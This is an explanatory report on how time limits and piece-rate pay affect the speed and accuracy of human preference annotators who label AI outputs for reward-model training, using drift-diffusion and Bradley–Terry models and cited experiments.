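# Time pressure, piece-rate pay and the speed–accuracy tradeoff in preference annotation

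## What annotators are asked to do and how their time is limited and paid

Preference annotation is paid work in which a person sees two outputs of an AI system and marks the better one. Companies and research groups use these choices to train reward models, which score outputs to guide the training of chatbots and other systems. Much of the work runs through outsourcing firms and online platforms. Clients often limit the time for each comparison, pay a fixed amount for each one completed, or do both. Either arrangement favors quick answers.

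People make more errors when they decide faster, which is called the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Psychologists often explain it with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, and hurrying lowers that boundary. The tradeoff is easy to measure when a task has right answers, but preference annotation usually has none, so it is less clear what counts as an error.

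### One comparison, from prompt to submitted choice

In the experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, saw a question from their own ChatGPT history and two answers side by side. They marked their preference on a five-point scale, with "much better" and "slightly better" options for each answer and a midpoint for pairs that seemed about equal. They could also add a note explaining their choice.

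Other studies offer different response options. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), annotators compared 20 pairs a session and marked each preference as strong or weak. *PATS* (2026) had teachers compare two tutoring dialogs and click "Left", "Right" or "No preference", and told them to avoid the last option unless they could not decide. Commercial work can require more than choosing an option. According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), contractors for OpenAI read a real user's prompt, summarize what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several responses. The rating scale runs from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. These ratings also imply comparisons, since a response rated six ranks above one rated four.

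In every version, the annotator has to read the prompt and both answers, sometimes check facts, compare the answers and submit a choice. The developer then fits a reward model to the choices and usually, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The same paper cites several studies in which noisy or flipped labels made the resulting system worse.

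### Utility differences and the Bradley–Terry formula

Annotation research borrows the word *utility* from economics to mean how good an option is by a person's own standard. The utility difference is how much better one answer is than the other by that standard, and a close pair is one with a small utility difference. On its own, a choice between A and B shows which answer the annotator prefers but not by how much. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap in *ResponseRank*.

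The Bradley–Terry model, the standard tool for the purpose, turns a utility difference into a probability:

P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

The choice sensitivity β sets how strongly a difference in utility affects the annotator's choice. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random between the two answers, and at a very high β the annotator almost always picks the better one. The table compares an annotator with β = 1 to one with β = 0.5, a reduction that haste might cause.

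| Utility difference | Chooses the better answer, β = 1 | Chooses the better answer, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (close pair) | 55% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 6 (obvious pair) | 99.8% | 95% |

Carelessness reduces accuracy most on pairs of intermediate difficulty. Even careful annotators do little better than chance on the closest pairs, so carelessness can't lower accuracy much there, and the obvious pairs are easy enough to judge correctly without much care.

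In training, the reward model's scores replace the utilities, and β is usually fixed at 1. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives a high probability to the annotators' choices. If haste halved everyone's sensitivity evenly, the learned score differences would be half as large but, with enough comparisons, in the right order. Haste does more harm when its effects are uneven. If hurried annotators favour features that are easy to notice in a skim, such as length or tidy formatting, the reward model learns to score those features highly, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

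### What "accuracy" means without an answer key

Accuracy is the share of choices that match a yardstick, and researchers use four.

Accuracy can be judged against the person's own ratings: they first rate each option alone, and a later choice is accurate if it goes to the option they rated higher. This respects individual taste, but psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one option and yet rate the other higher, even when they aren't hurried.

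A hurried choice can be compared with one that the same person, or a similar one, makes with plenty of time. The measured effect of hurry then depends on how stable unhurried choices are. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 58.6% for the 29 pairs where they had first marked one answer as "slightly" better and 73.9% for the 46 marked "much" better. This gap fits the Bradley–Terry model, but with so few pairs it could be partly chance. If we set ties aside and treat all pairs as equally hard, 68% agreement is what we would expect from people who pick their usual favorite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A hurried choice checked against a single unhurried one will therefore look worse than it is, because some mismatches come from variation in the unhurried choices.

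In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 415 crowdworkers sort segments of scientific abstracts into categories such as "method" or "finding". Even after the researchers combined 20 labels per segment, the best result was 81.5% accuracy. Expert judgment is a suitable standard for a task like this, where training helps people see the right answer. It is much less suitable for questions of tone, because an expert who prefers a brisk reply has no claim to overrule a reader who prefers a warm one.

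Accuracy can also be measured as agreement with most other annotators. This measure is cheap, and He and colleagues used it alongside expert labels to find weak workers. Yet annotators often disagree for good reason. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people compared the same 100 pairs of long answers, and their agreement reached a Fleiss κ of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the majority is also a poor way to detect rushing when most annotators are rushed.

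Consistency is how reliably a person's choices follow one underlying ordering of the options. Unlike accuracy, it can be measured without an outside standard. It does not guarantee accuracy, since an annotator who always clicks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but wrong whenever the shorter one is better.

All of this assumes that annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that they always do, and treat preference annotation as a measurement problem of the kind survey researchers have studied for sixty years. People asked for an opinion they do not hold tend to supply one anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In other cases they form a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes salient, so their answer changes with the wording or the day. The wording of the question can also cause disagreement, since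 two careful annotators may interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as supportive.

To see how common such failures are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where one annotator rated near-identical material twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which prompt and response were exactly identical, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the shares do not mean that most annotations reflect no real preference. The researchers expect stable preferences wherever one answer is clearly better.

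Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly an artifact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. No one has tested whether such filtering yields a better reward model.

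Extra time can help annotators find a preference or work out which answer is correct, but only up to a point. When they have no view about a pair, it may only make them take longer to choose arbitrarily.

### Three sources of haste

A hard time limit ends the task or cancels the payment when time runs out. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a freelance communications expert whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Raters already faced such limits when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. They had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better of two responses, and Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reported that some complained they were guessing because they had no time to research the answers.

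An expected time is an estimate or target that the annotator may exceed, subject to any penalty the employer sets. An on-screen timer can be a target or a limit, depending on what happens when it reaches zero. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces the Guardian's account of a worker who rated output from Google's Gemini models and whose timer was cut from 30 minutes per task to 15, with roughly 500 words per response to read, fact-check and rate. An hourly rate can also depend on an expected time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a task of about 30 minutes at $14 an hour. If a platform pays that as a flat $7, a participant who takes 45 minutes earns $9.33 an hour.

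A piece rate is a fixed payment for each finished comparison, however long it takes. It sets no time limit, but an annotator who spends ten minutes on one pair has less time for other paid comparisons. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, warns that flat payments reward speed over accuracy and leave slow and careful workers with very low wages. It adds that a uniform price is a particular problem when items differ in difficulty.

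A hard three-minute limit cuts short long or difficult comparisons but doesn't affect one that takes a minute, while a piece rate gives annotators the same reason to hurry on every pair. The two problems need different remedies, because a longer limit gives no reason to slow down to annotators who already finish early to earn more. Some annotators face neither pressure. The legal experts whom Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited for *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically earned $100 to $150 an hour, could skip tasks outside their field, and could spread the work over several sittings.

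### Effective hourly pay and the time it takes to read

Effective hourly pay is piece-rate earnings divided by the hours worked. At $0.60 a comparison, an annotator who spends four careful minutes on each pair finishes 15 in an hour and earns $9, while one who skims each pair in 90 seconds finishes 40 and earns $24. Unpaid time lowers both figures. If instructions and waiting take up ten minutes of the hour, the careful annotator earns $7.50.

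The opportunity cost of time is what a person gives up by spending another second on the current item. For the skimmer it is two thirds of a cent per second, so slowing from 90 seconds to four minutes on one pair would cost $1.00 in forgone earnings, more than the pair pays.

The 90-second comparison also leaves too little time to read both answers. At about 250 words a minute, two 300-word answers take 144 seconds, not counting the time to read the prompt, check facts or think about the choice. In 90 seconds the same reader covers 375 words, which is the first answer and a quarter of the second, and so has to choose after reading only part of the text. To finish both, the annotator would have to read at 400 words a minute and would have no time left to decide.

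Real comparisons can take far longer than four minutes. Annotators for CH-Wang and colleagues took 419 seconds on average to make a plain A/B choice between two long answers to a difficult question. At $0.60 a pair, an annotator working at that pace would earn $5.15 an hour.

### Response times and gold questions

Response time, measured from when an annotator sees a pair to when they submit a choice, is the obvious evidence of haste. Employers can log it at no extra cost, but the figure depends on what is excluded. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports about 56 seconds of active work per judgment after removing idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, a rule that may also discard time spent reading. CH-Wang and colleagues instead dropped items with times unusually far from the median.

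A short response time may mean that the annotator rushed or that the pair was easy, since people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Response times also vary with the annotator's usual speed and the length of the text, which makes them harder to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within each annotator's own work and still found them a poor guide to preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset whose annotators also had to give reasons and category ratings for each choice.

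Employers therefore also check quality with gold questions, which are items with a known answer hidden among the others. *PATS* included a few control pairs in which one dialog was clearly better or worse, randomized the order of the two dialogs, and collected at least three judgments on each pair. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) explains such checks with a model in which an annotator either commits to an item, making a choice that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, or labels it at random. With enough gold questions, an employer can identify someone who often labels at random.

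Gold questions are much less effective at catching an annotator who skims. A gold question on preferences has to use an obvious pair, because the employer could not claim to know the answer for any other pair. At a utility difference of 6, the annotator with halved sensitivity in the table above still answers 95% of gold questions correctly, but at a difference of 1, halving sensitivity lowers accuracy from 73% to 62%.

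## How a faster decision becomes a less reliable one

The drift-diffusion model links the time an annotator spends on a pair to the chance of choosing the better answer. While comparing the answers, the annotator gathers evidence, such as a clear explanation in answer A or a doubtful claim in answer B, and keeps a running total that rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. The annotator chooses A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a, so the boundary a is how much net evidence the annotator needs before answering.

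On average, the total moves towards the better answer at a speed v = kΔu, called the drift, where Δu is the utility difference between the answers and k measures how efficiently the annotator turns that difference into evidence. The total also varies randomly, by an amount σ per unit of time, because attention wanders and a single sentence can give a misleading impression of the whole answer.

Waiting helps because drift adds up faster than noise. Suppose a pair has Δu = 0.5, k and σ are both 1, and there are no boundaries. After one unit of time, say a minute, the total has moved 0.5 towards the better answer on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and it points to the wrong answer 31% of the time. After four units, the average movement and the standard deviation are both 2, and the total points to the wrong answer 16% of the time.

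### From the boundary to choice sensitivity

Suppose A is the better answer. For every path of the running total that ends at +a, there is a mirror-image path of the same length that ends at −a. The drift makes the path to +a more likely than its mirror image by a factor of e^(2av/σ²), however long the two paths are. The odds of a correct choice are therefore e^(2av/σ²) to 1, which gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/σ²))

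Accuracy here means choosing the answer with the higher utility for that annotator. The decision time follows from a second observation: on average, the final total equals the drift multiplied by the time taken. The final total is +a after a correct choice and −a after an error, so its average is a × (accuracy − error rate), which simplifies to a × tanh(av/σ²). The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Dividing by v gives

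mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/σ²)

At an exact tie v is zero, and the mean decision time is a²/σ². These times leave out reading, which comes on top.

Replacing v with kΔu in the accuracy formula gives the Bradley–Terry formula with choice sensitivity β = 2ak/σ². Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) point out this equivalence for reward models in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) makes the same point for the logit model, the economists' version of Bradley–Terry. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places the boundaries at ±½ and sets drift equal to the utility difference, which makes β equal to 1, the value that reward-model training usually assumes.

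By this equivalence, an annotator who hurries by settling for half as much evidence has half the choice sensitivity, and the curve that relates choices to utility differences becomes flatter. Choices alone cannot show that a lower boundary was the cause, because an annotator who knows little about the topic, and so has a low k, produces the same flat curve. Decision times can distinguish the two causes, because the time spent on a tie depends on a and not on k, so only a lower boundary shortens it.

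Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, tested the two formulas on people who judged whether a field of flickering dots was drifting left or right. Judgments were faster and more accurate when more dots moved together. In the model, a single sensitivity value accounts for both changes, so the researchers estimated it separately from response times and from accuracy. The two estimates agreed closely for six observers. In a second experiment, two observers aimed for an average response time of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the hardest displays. Time pressure acted almost entirely by lowering the fitted boundary, which fell from about 1.3 under the slowest instruction to 0.5 under the fastest, while sensitivity rose only from 25 to 28.

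Both of those observers co-wrote the paper, and judging dots is very different from comparing chatbot answers. The difference matters most for reading. The dots supplied evidence at the same rate however briefly the observers watched, but an annotator who skips the second half of an answer never sees the evidence there, so k may fall along with a. If both halve, choice sensitivity drops to a quarter. An annotator who would have chosen the better answer 90% of the time then does so 63% of the time, compared with 75% if only a had halved.

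### Which pairs lose the most accuracy

The table compares a careful annotator with a = 1.5 to a hurried one with a = 0.75, keeping k and σ at 1. Their choice sensitivities are 3 and 1.5.

| Utility difference | Accuracy, a = 1.5 | Accuracy, a = 0.75 | Loss in points | Mean decision time, a = 1.5 | Mean decision time, a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 54% | 3.7 | 2.23 | 0.56 |
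| 0.5 | 82% | 68% | 13.8 | 1.91 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 75% | 15.0 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 95% | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Haste reduces accuracy most on pairs of intermediate difficulty, as in the previous section's Bradley–Terry table. The loss peaks at a utility difference of about 0.7, where the careful annotator is right about 89% of the time.

In proportional terms, though, hurrying affects close pairs most. At a difference of 0.1, the careful annotator beats a coin toss by 7 percentage points and the hurried one by fewer than 4, so hurrying removes about half of the advantage over chance. At a difference of 2, it removes only a tenth. Weighting each error by how much worse the chosen answer is moves the peak loss to a larger difference, about 1.15, where the careful annotator is right 97% of the time. The proportional loss matters more for ranking two nearly equal chatbots, while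 the weighted loss matters more for avoiding rewards for plainly worse answers.

Halving the boundary cuts the decision time on a tie to a quarter, because that time is proportional to a². On an obvious pair, it cuts the time only to about half. Hurrying therefore saves the most time on ties, where deliberation helps least. Ideally, an annotator would lower the boundary only for ties, but nobody can tell whether a pair is a tie before reading it.

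### When the annotator leans to one side

So far the running total has started at zero, halfway between the boundaries. An annotator who expects longer answers to be better, or who has found the left-hand answer better several times in a row, may start closer to one boundary. When two answers are equally good, a total that starts a distance z towards one side ends on that side with probability (a + z)/(2a). With z = 0.25, the favored side wins 58% of these ties at the high boundary and 67% at the low one. The same bias has more effect at the low boundary because the hurried annotator collects less evidence that could outweigh it.

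The damage is clearer in near-ties. When the utility difference is 0.1 and the better answer is on the favored side, the careful annotator chooses it 65% of the time and the hurried one 70%. When it is on the other side, they choose it 49% and 37% of the time. Averaged over both cases, the hurried annotator's accuracy is 53%, against 54% without any bias, so an employer who looked only at the average would barely notice the effect. To be chosen half the time, an answer on the disfavored side must be better by about 0.11 when the annotator is careful and 0.48 when the annotator is hurried.

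How much this matters for a reward model depends on what the annotator favors. If annotators favor the answer on the left side of the screen, randomizing the order, as *PATS* did, makes the bias help better and worse answers equally often. If they favor longer or tidily formatted answers, randomizing the order doesn't help, because they favor the same answer wherever it appears, and the reward model learns this bias more strongly from hurried annotators.

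Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, found this kind of amplification in an experiment on sharing money. Each of the 102 participants made 200 choices between a selfish split and a more generous one, such as 95 for themselves and 18 for a stranger, or 85 and 21. In one block of 50 choices they had to answer within 2 seconds, and in another they had to wait 10 seconds before answering. In the other two blocks they could take as long as they liked.

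Under the 2-second limit, people who were generous when they had unlimited time became more generous, and selfish people became more selfish. Without a starting bias, time pressure should have pushed everyone's choices towards 50–50. The forced delay made selfish people less selfish, but its effect on generous people was too small to distinguish from chance. In Chen and Krajbich's simulations, narrowing the boundaries made choices more extreme when each simulated participant started closer to their preferred side, and moved choices towards 50–50 when all of them started in the middle.

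They also estimated each person's starting point from the untimed choices alone, and these estimates predicted who would become more generous under pressure than under delay. Allowing for a starting bias improved the model's fit for 71 of the 102 people. However, a plain logistic formula predicted new choices slightly better than the model for the people whom pressure made more selfish, and the statistical evidence for the two main effects of the time limit was only moderate (P = 0.024 and P = 0.041). The direction of the result is still hard to dismiss, because random variation in the untimed choices would have made the most generous and most selfish people look more moderate the next time they chose, not more extreme.

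Participants in the sharing task always knew that the two options represented selfishness and generosity, so they could lean towards one from the start. An annotator has to see the answers first, and this difference could weaken or strengthen the effect. A glance may be enough for an annotator to start leaning towards one answer. In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, Lee and Pezzulo (2026) suggest that people form a rough value for each option while they are still recognizing it, and that deliberation starts from there.

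Lee and Pezzulo also consider a source of systematic error that needs no starting bias: early evidence may differ in kind from late evidence. Someone choosing between a chocolate bar and an orange may consider taste first, and health only if taste does not decide the choice. In annotation, length and layout are visible within seconds, while a factual error may take minutes to find, so a hurried annotator would miss the slower kind of evidence almost completely. The idea is plausible, but in their simulations of real snack choices, versions of the model with separate evidence for taste and nutrition matched the consistency of people's choices less well than the simple version.

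### Information per hour of annotation

Hurried annotators finish more pairs, and the extra labels might make up for the lower quality of each one. The calculation below is original to this report and derived from the formulas above. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. The variance of a good estimate is about one divided by the total information.

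Under the Bradley–Terry formula, one label carries information β²p(1−p) about the utility difference, where p is the probability of choosing A. On a near-tie, p is close to ½, so the information is about β²/4, or a²k²/σ⁴ after substituting β = 2ak/σ². The decision takes about a²/σ², so the information per unit of decision time is about k²/σ², which does not depend on the boundary a. A hurried annotator with half the boundary provides a quarter of the information in a quarter of the time, so on near-ties hurrying does not reduce the information collected per hour of deciding.

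But annotators also have to read. If reading takes a fixed time R for each pair, the information per unit of total time becomes

(k²/σ²) × a² / (a² + Rσ²)

which rises with a. The slower annotator gets more out of each reading. Suppose that the unit of time is a minute and that reading takes 2.4 minutes, the time worked out earlier for two 300-word answers. The table shows how much work it takes to measure the difference in a near-tie with a standard error of 0.1.

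| | Careful, a = 1.5 | Hurried, a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Information per label | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| Labels needed | 44 | 178 |
| Hours of deciding | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Hours including reading | 3.4 | 8.8 |

The hurried annotators need more than two and a half times as many hours. Under a fixed piece rate, the buyer also pays for four times as many labels.

The result assumes that the buyer knows the annotators' sensitivity, which is needed to convert choices into utility differences, that annotators make errors independently of one another, and that no one starts with a bias. Shared errors and biases would make haste look worse. With the starting bias of 0.25, hurried annotators choose the favored side of a tie 67% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a utility difference of 0.46. Collecting 178 labels would measure that false difference quite precisely. The calculation also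 assumes that both annotators spend the same time reading. A hurried annotator who skims would save some of the 2.4 minutes but would probably have a lower k.

Slowing down increases the information an annotator supplies per minute only up to a point. On a pair with a difference of 0.5, counting reading time, the hurried annotator supplies 0.17 units of information a minute and the careful one 0.31. An even slower annotator, with a = 3, supplies only 0.21, because the choice is by then nearly certain and further thought adds little. On obvious pairs, the hurried annotator supplies more information per minute than the careful one, about five times as much at a difference of 2. The careful annotator almost never errs on such a pair, so the choices cannot show whether the difference is 2 or 3, while the hurried annotator's occasional errors give some indication of its size. This helps only a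 buyer who wants to know how much better an answer is, since both annotators identify the better one at least 95% of the time.

### Using response times to measure strength of preference

Sawarni and colleagues show that the same difficulty affects reward models. When a model learns from choices alone, the error in its estimates can grow exponentially with the size of the true differences, because strong preferences produce almost identical choices. They propose adding response times, which makes the error grow much more slowly. In the drift-diffusion model, a strong preference produces a quick answer, and when a is fixed at 1, the utility difference equals the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average decision time. Kaufmann and colleagues also treat quick answers as a sign of strong preference.

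A quick answer indicates a strong preference only if the speed comes from a large utility difference and not from a low boundary. In the table of accuracies above, the hurried annotator takes 0.56 units of time on an exact tie, while the careful annotator takes 0.75 on an obvious pair. A reward model trained on both annotators' times as if they shared one boundary would fit the hurried annotator's ties as strong preferences.

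When the boundary a is unknown, the method of Sawarni and colleagues estimates the utility difference divided by a. If everyone has the same boundary, this only rescales the scores. If boundaries differ, the same pair looks twice as far apart in the hurried annotator's data as in the careful one's. Estimates from choices alone have the opposite error and make the pair look half as far apart. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* sets one boundary for all annotators, including groups with different preferences, so differences in how much annotators hurry would appear in its estimates as differences in preference. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024), an economics paper, similarly warns that response time alone may be an unreliable sign of how hard a problem is.

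### Giving up on a pair that stays undecided

With a constant boundary, an annotator's quick answers to a given pair are no less accurate than their slow ones, because the odds of a correct choice depend on whether the total ends at +a or −a, not on when it gets there. An annotator who requires less evidence is still less reliable overall.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, prove a general version of this result. For any one pair, accuracy falls with decision time if the boundary falls, rises if it rises, and stays constant if it is constant. In many experiments slower choices are less accurate, which suggests that people lower their boundary as they deliberate. The theorem does not apply when someone else sets the stopping time, for instance by interrupting at random. In that case, a person interrupted later has seen more evidence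 and is more likely to be right.

The simple model's errors also point towards falling boundaries. Lee and Pezzulo pooled the snack choices of 457 people and split them by how close the two snacks were in each person's own ratings. People chose in line with their ratings 76% of the time on the harder half and 93% on the easier half, with median response times of 2.2 and 2.0 seconds. The simple model, fitted to the same people, predicted 66% and 96%, with average times of 3.2 and 2.2 seconds. People therefore slowed down much less on hard choices than the model predicted. A falling boundary would explain this, but it would not so easily explain why their hard choices were also more consistent with their ratings than predicted, because stopping early should make choices less consistent.

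Fudenberg and colleagues ask which boundary is best for a person who wants the better option but loses a constant amount for every moment of deliberation. The answer depends on what the person knows at the start. Suppose the person knows that one option is better by exactly 1 but not which one. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the person faces the same problem as at the beginning, with the same amount at stake, and should keep the same boundary.

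Usually, though, people do not know how far apart two options are. If the evidence stays balanced, the options are probably nearly equal, and further thought can gain little. Suppose that the options' values vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 1, and that the evidence about each is equally noisy. The typical difference between the two options is about 1.4 before any deliberation and about 0.6 after four units of time with balanced evidence. The person has learned that the choice matters less than it might have, so they should settle for less evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the best boundary falls to zero, in proportion to 1/t at long times.

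Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, gives their approximate formula for the boundary at time t:

b(t) = 1 / (2c × (1/σ₀² + t/α²))

Here c is the cost of time, σ₀ is the spread of the options' values before any deliberation and α is the noise in the evidence about each option. A wider spread raises the boundary because more is at stake, and doubling the cost of time halves the boundary. With σ₀ and α at 1 and c at 0.2, the boundary is 1.25 after one unit of time and 0.5 after four. If two options differ in utility by 0.5, a person who answers after one unit picks the better option in 65% of cases, and a person who answers after four picks it in 56%. The slower answer is less reliable even though the person has behaved optimally. The formula is most accurate at long times, so these figures are only illustrative.

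Pay affects decisions through the cost of time. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, when that cost is very high, the best boundary is low and nearly constant, so a badly rushed person should behave much like the hurried annotator in the earlier tables. The cost of time can also explain why people who answer quickly often make more mistakes on reasoning tests, even though each person's quick answers are often their better ones. People with a high cost of time have low boundaries on every question, while any one person answers quickly when the evidence is clear. A hard deadline makes the boundary fall for a different reason, since evidence that arrives after the limit is useless. It therefore mainly affects the pairs that take longest, which tend to be the close ones.

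Bhui tested the theory with a version of the moving-dots task in which some dots moved left, some moved right and the rest moved at random. Participants earned money in proportion to the number of dots moving in the direction they chose, so choosing well was worth more when the evidence was stronger. Twenty-three students at the California Institute of Technology each made 200 choices, taking about four seconds on average and picking the more valuable direction roughly two-thirds of the time. For most of the students, a falling boundary explained the data better than a constant one. Both matched average speed and accuracy, but only falling boundaries reproduced how rare very slow answers were. The theory's formula also outperformed a more flexible falling curve. However, Bhui compared only models with few parameters, so the result rules out a constant boundary less firmly.

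Those conditions suited the theory unusually well. Bhui told the participants how the dot counts varied, and they were students with enough mathematical training to understand this. An annotator starts a new pair with only a rough idea of how much two chatbot answers tend to differ. A bigger difference is that Bhui's participants earned more when they chose the better direction, whereas an annotator receives the same fee for either answer unless someone checks the choice. An annotator whose choices go unchecked has no financial reason to keep deliberating, however much the answers differ, and the boundary that maximizes their earnings can be much lower than the one that serves the reward model.

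## What a piece rate rewards in theory

For an annotator on a piece rate, how long it pays to think depends on what an error costs. The annotator's earnings per minute are

R(a) = (w − c × e(a)) / (T0 + D(a))

where w is the piece rate, c is the expected penalty per error and T0 is the reading time. The drift-diffusion formulas give the error rate e(a) and the mean decision time D(a) at boundary a. The top line is the average pay for one comparison, and the bottom line is the time it takes. The penalty is an average over checked and unchecked work, so an employer who checks one comparison in ten and deducts $10 for each error imposes an expected penalty of $1. According to *Learning to maximize reward rate*, the reward rate in the drift-diffusion model has a single peak as the boundary changes, so there is one best boundary.

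The table uses a piece rate of $1, two minutes of reading and a utility difference of 0.5, with k and σ both still 1.

| Expected penalty per error | Best boundary | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | $30.00 |
| $1 | 0.45 | 61% | 0.2 minutes | $16.66 |
| $2 | 1.32 | 79% | 1.5 minutes | $9.84 |
| $4 | 2.55 | 93% | 4.4 minutes | $6.70 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, every second of deliberation lowers earnings, so annotators earn the most by clicking at random. A $1 penalty cancels the fee for a wrong answer, but it gives annotators little reason to deliberate, because guessing every time still earns $15 an hour, only $1.66 less than the best strategy. A $4 penalty takes back the fee and another $3. It raises accuracy to 93%, but it cuts earnings from 28 cents a minute under the $1 penalty to 11 cents, and annotators with better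 options will leave.

The buyer then has to pay more. The best boundary depends only on the ratio of penalty to piece rate, so doubling the piece rate to $2 while keeping the penalty at $4 lowers accuracy from 93% to 79%. To keep 93% accuracy and let the annotator earn $16.66 an hour, the buyer could either raise the piece rate to $2.49 and the penalty to $9.95, or leave both at their original levels and add $9.96 an hour in base pay. Base pay does not change the best boundary because it adds the same amount at every boundary. Either way, a comparison costs the buyer about $1.77.

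### Skimming and close pairs

The formula makes piece rates look better than they are because it fixes the reading time. An annotator can also save time by skimming, which lowers the drift. Suppose that skimming halves both the reading time and k. Under the $1 penalty, a skimmer earns up to $30.46 an hour, nearly twice as much as a reader, and chooses the better answer 51.5% of the time. Under the $2 penalty, reading pays better, at $9.84 an hour against $7.42. The penalty at which reading starts to pay better depends on how much skimming lowers the drift, and the halving assumed here is a guess.

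An annotator who clicked at random every six seconds without reading would earn $300 an hour under the $1 penalty if nobody intervened. Because a random click is wrong half the time, random clicking stops being profitable only when the expected penalty for a wrong answer reaches twice the piece rate, however fast the annotator clicks.

Close pairs make the problem worse. At a utility difference of 0.1 and a $1 penalty, the best boundary for someone who reads both answers falls to 0.1, and accuracy is 50.5%. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, state the general principle that people with a lower drift should decide faster, because extra low-quality evidence is worth little. With a $4 penalty, deliberation would be worthwhile, but it would take over 80 minutes a pair and earn at most 40 cents an hour, so an annotator offered only such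 pairs would do better to find other work.

### Whether people behave this way

Leng, Yee and colleagues tested a formula similar to the earnings formula, but with a term subtracted for the effort of concentrating harder, in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021). Thirty-two people did the Stroop task, in which they had to name the color of a word while ignoring its meaning. They could answer as many items as they liked in intervals of 8 to 12 seconds. Each correct answer earned 1 or 10 cents and each error cost 1 or 10 cents, and participants knew the amounts before each interval.

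In Leng and colleagues' study, higher fines made people slower and more accurate, while higher pay made them faster and left accuracy about the same. In the fitted drift-diffusion model, higher fines raised the boundary, and higher pay raised the drift and slightly lowered the boundary. The result supports the formula's prediction about penalties. It is weaker evidence that a higher piece rate alone will make annotators concentrate, because Leng and colleagues paid only for correct answers.

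Taylor and colleagues found that people are often more careful than a formula like this predicts. In three experiments, students judged the direction of moving dots, some in blocks of 60 seconds and others in blocks of 40 judgments. Every group required more evidence before answering than would have maximized correct answers per minute, although they moved closer to the best amount with practice. When the researchers removed an extra delay after errors, which made hurrying more worthwhile, the students were even further from the best amount.

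These students worked for course credit, so deciding too slowly cost them no money. The researchers also excluded 91 of 434 recruits because their accuracy was below 60%. Some of them may have found the task hard, but the rule would also have removed anyone who clicked at random. The experiments therefore show that many people do not cut corners whenever they can, but they provide little information about the minority who do.

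### Paying for the output that can be counted

The earnings formula assumes that the employer can penalize errors. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider what happens when the employer can measure only part of the job. In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

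They assume that attention to one part of the job leaves less for the other, that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and that the job is worthless to the homeowner if the unmeasured part gets no attention. Under these conditions, the best contract is a fixed payment. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's attention to speed. A penalty for finishing on time would make the contractor neglect speed and work less overall. With neither, the contractor has no reason to favor either part of the job and can follow the homeowner's wishes. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, so it does not depend on the usual argument that fixed pay protects workers from bad luck.

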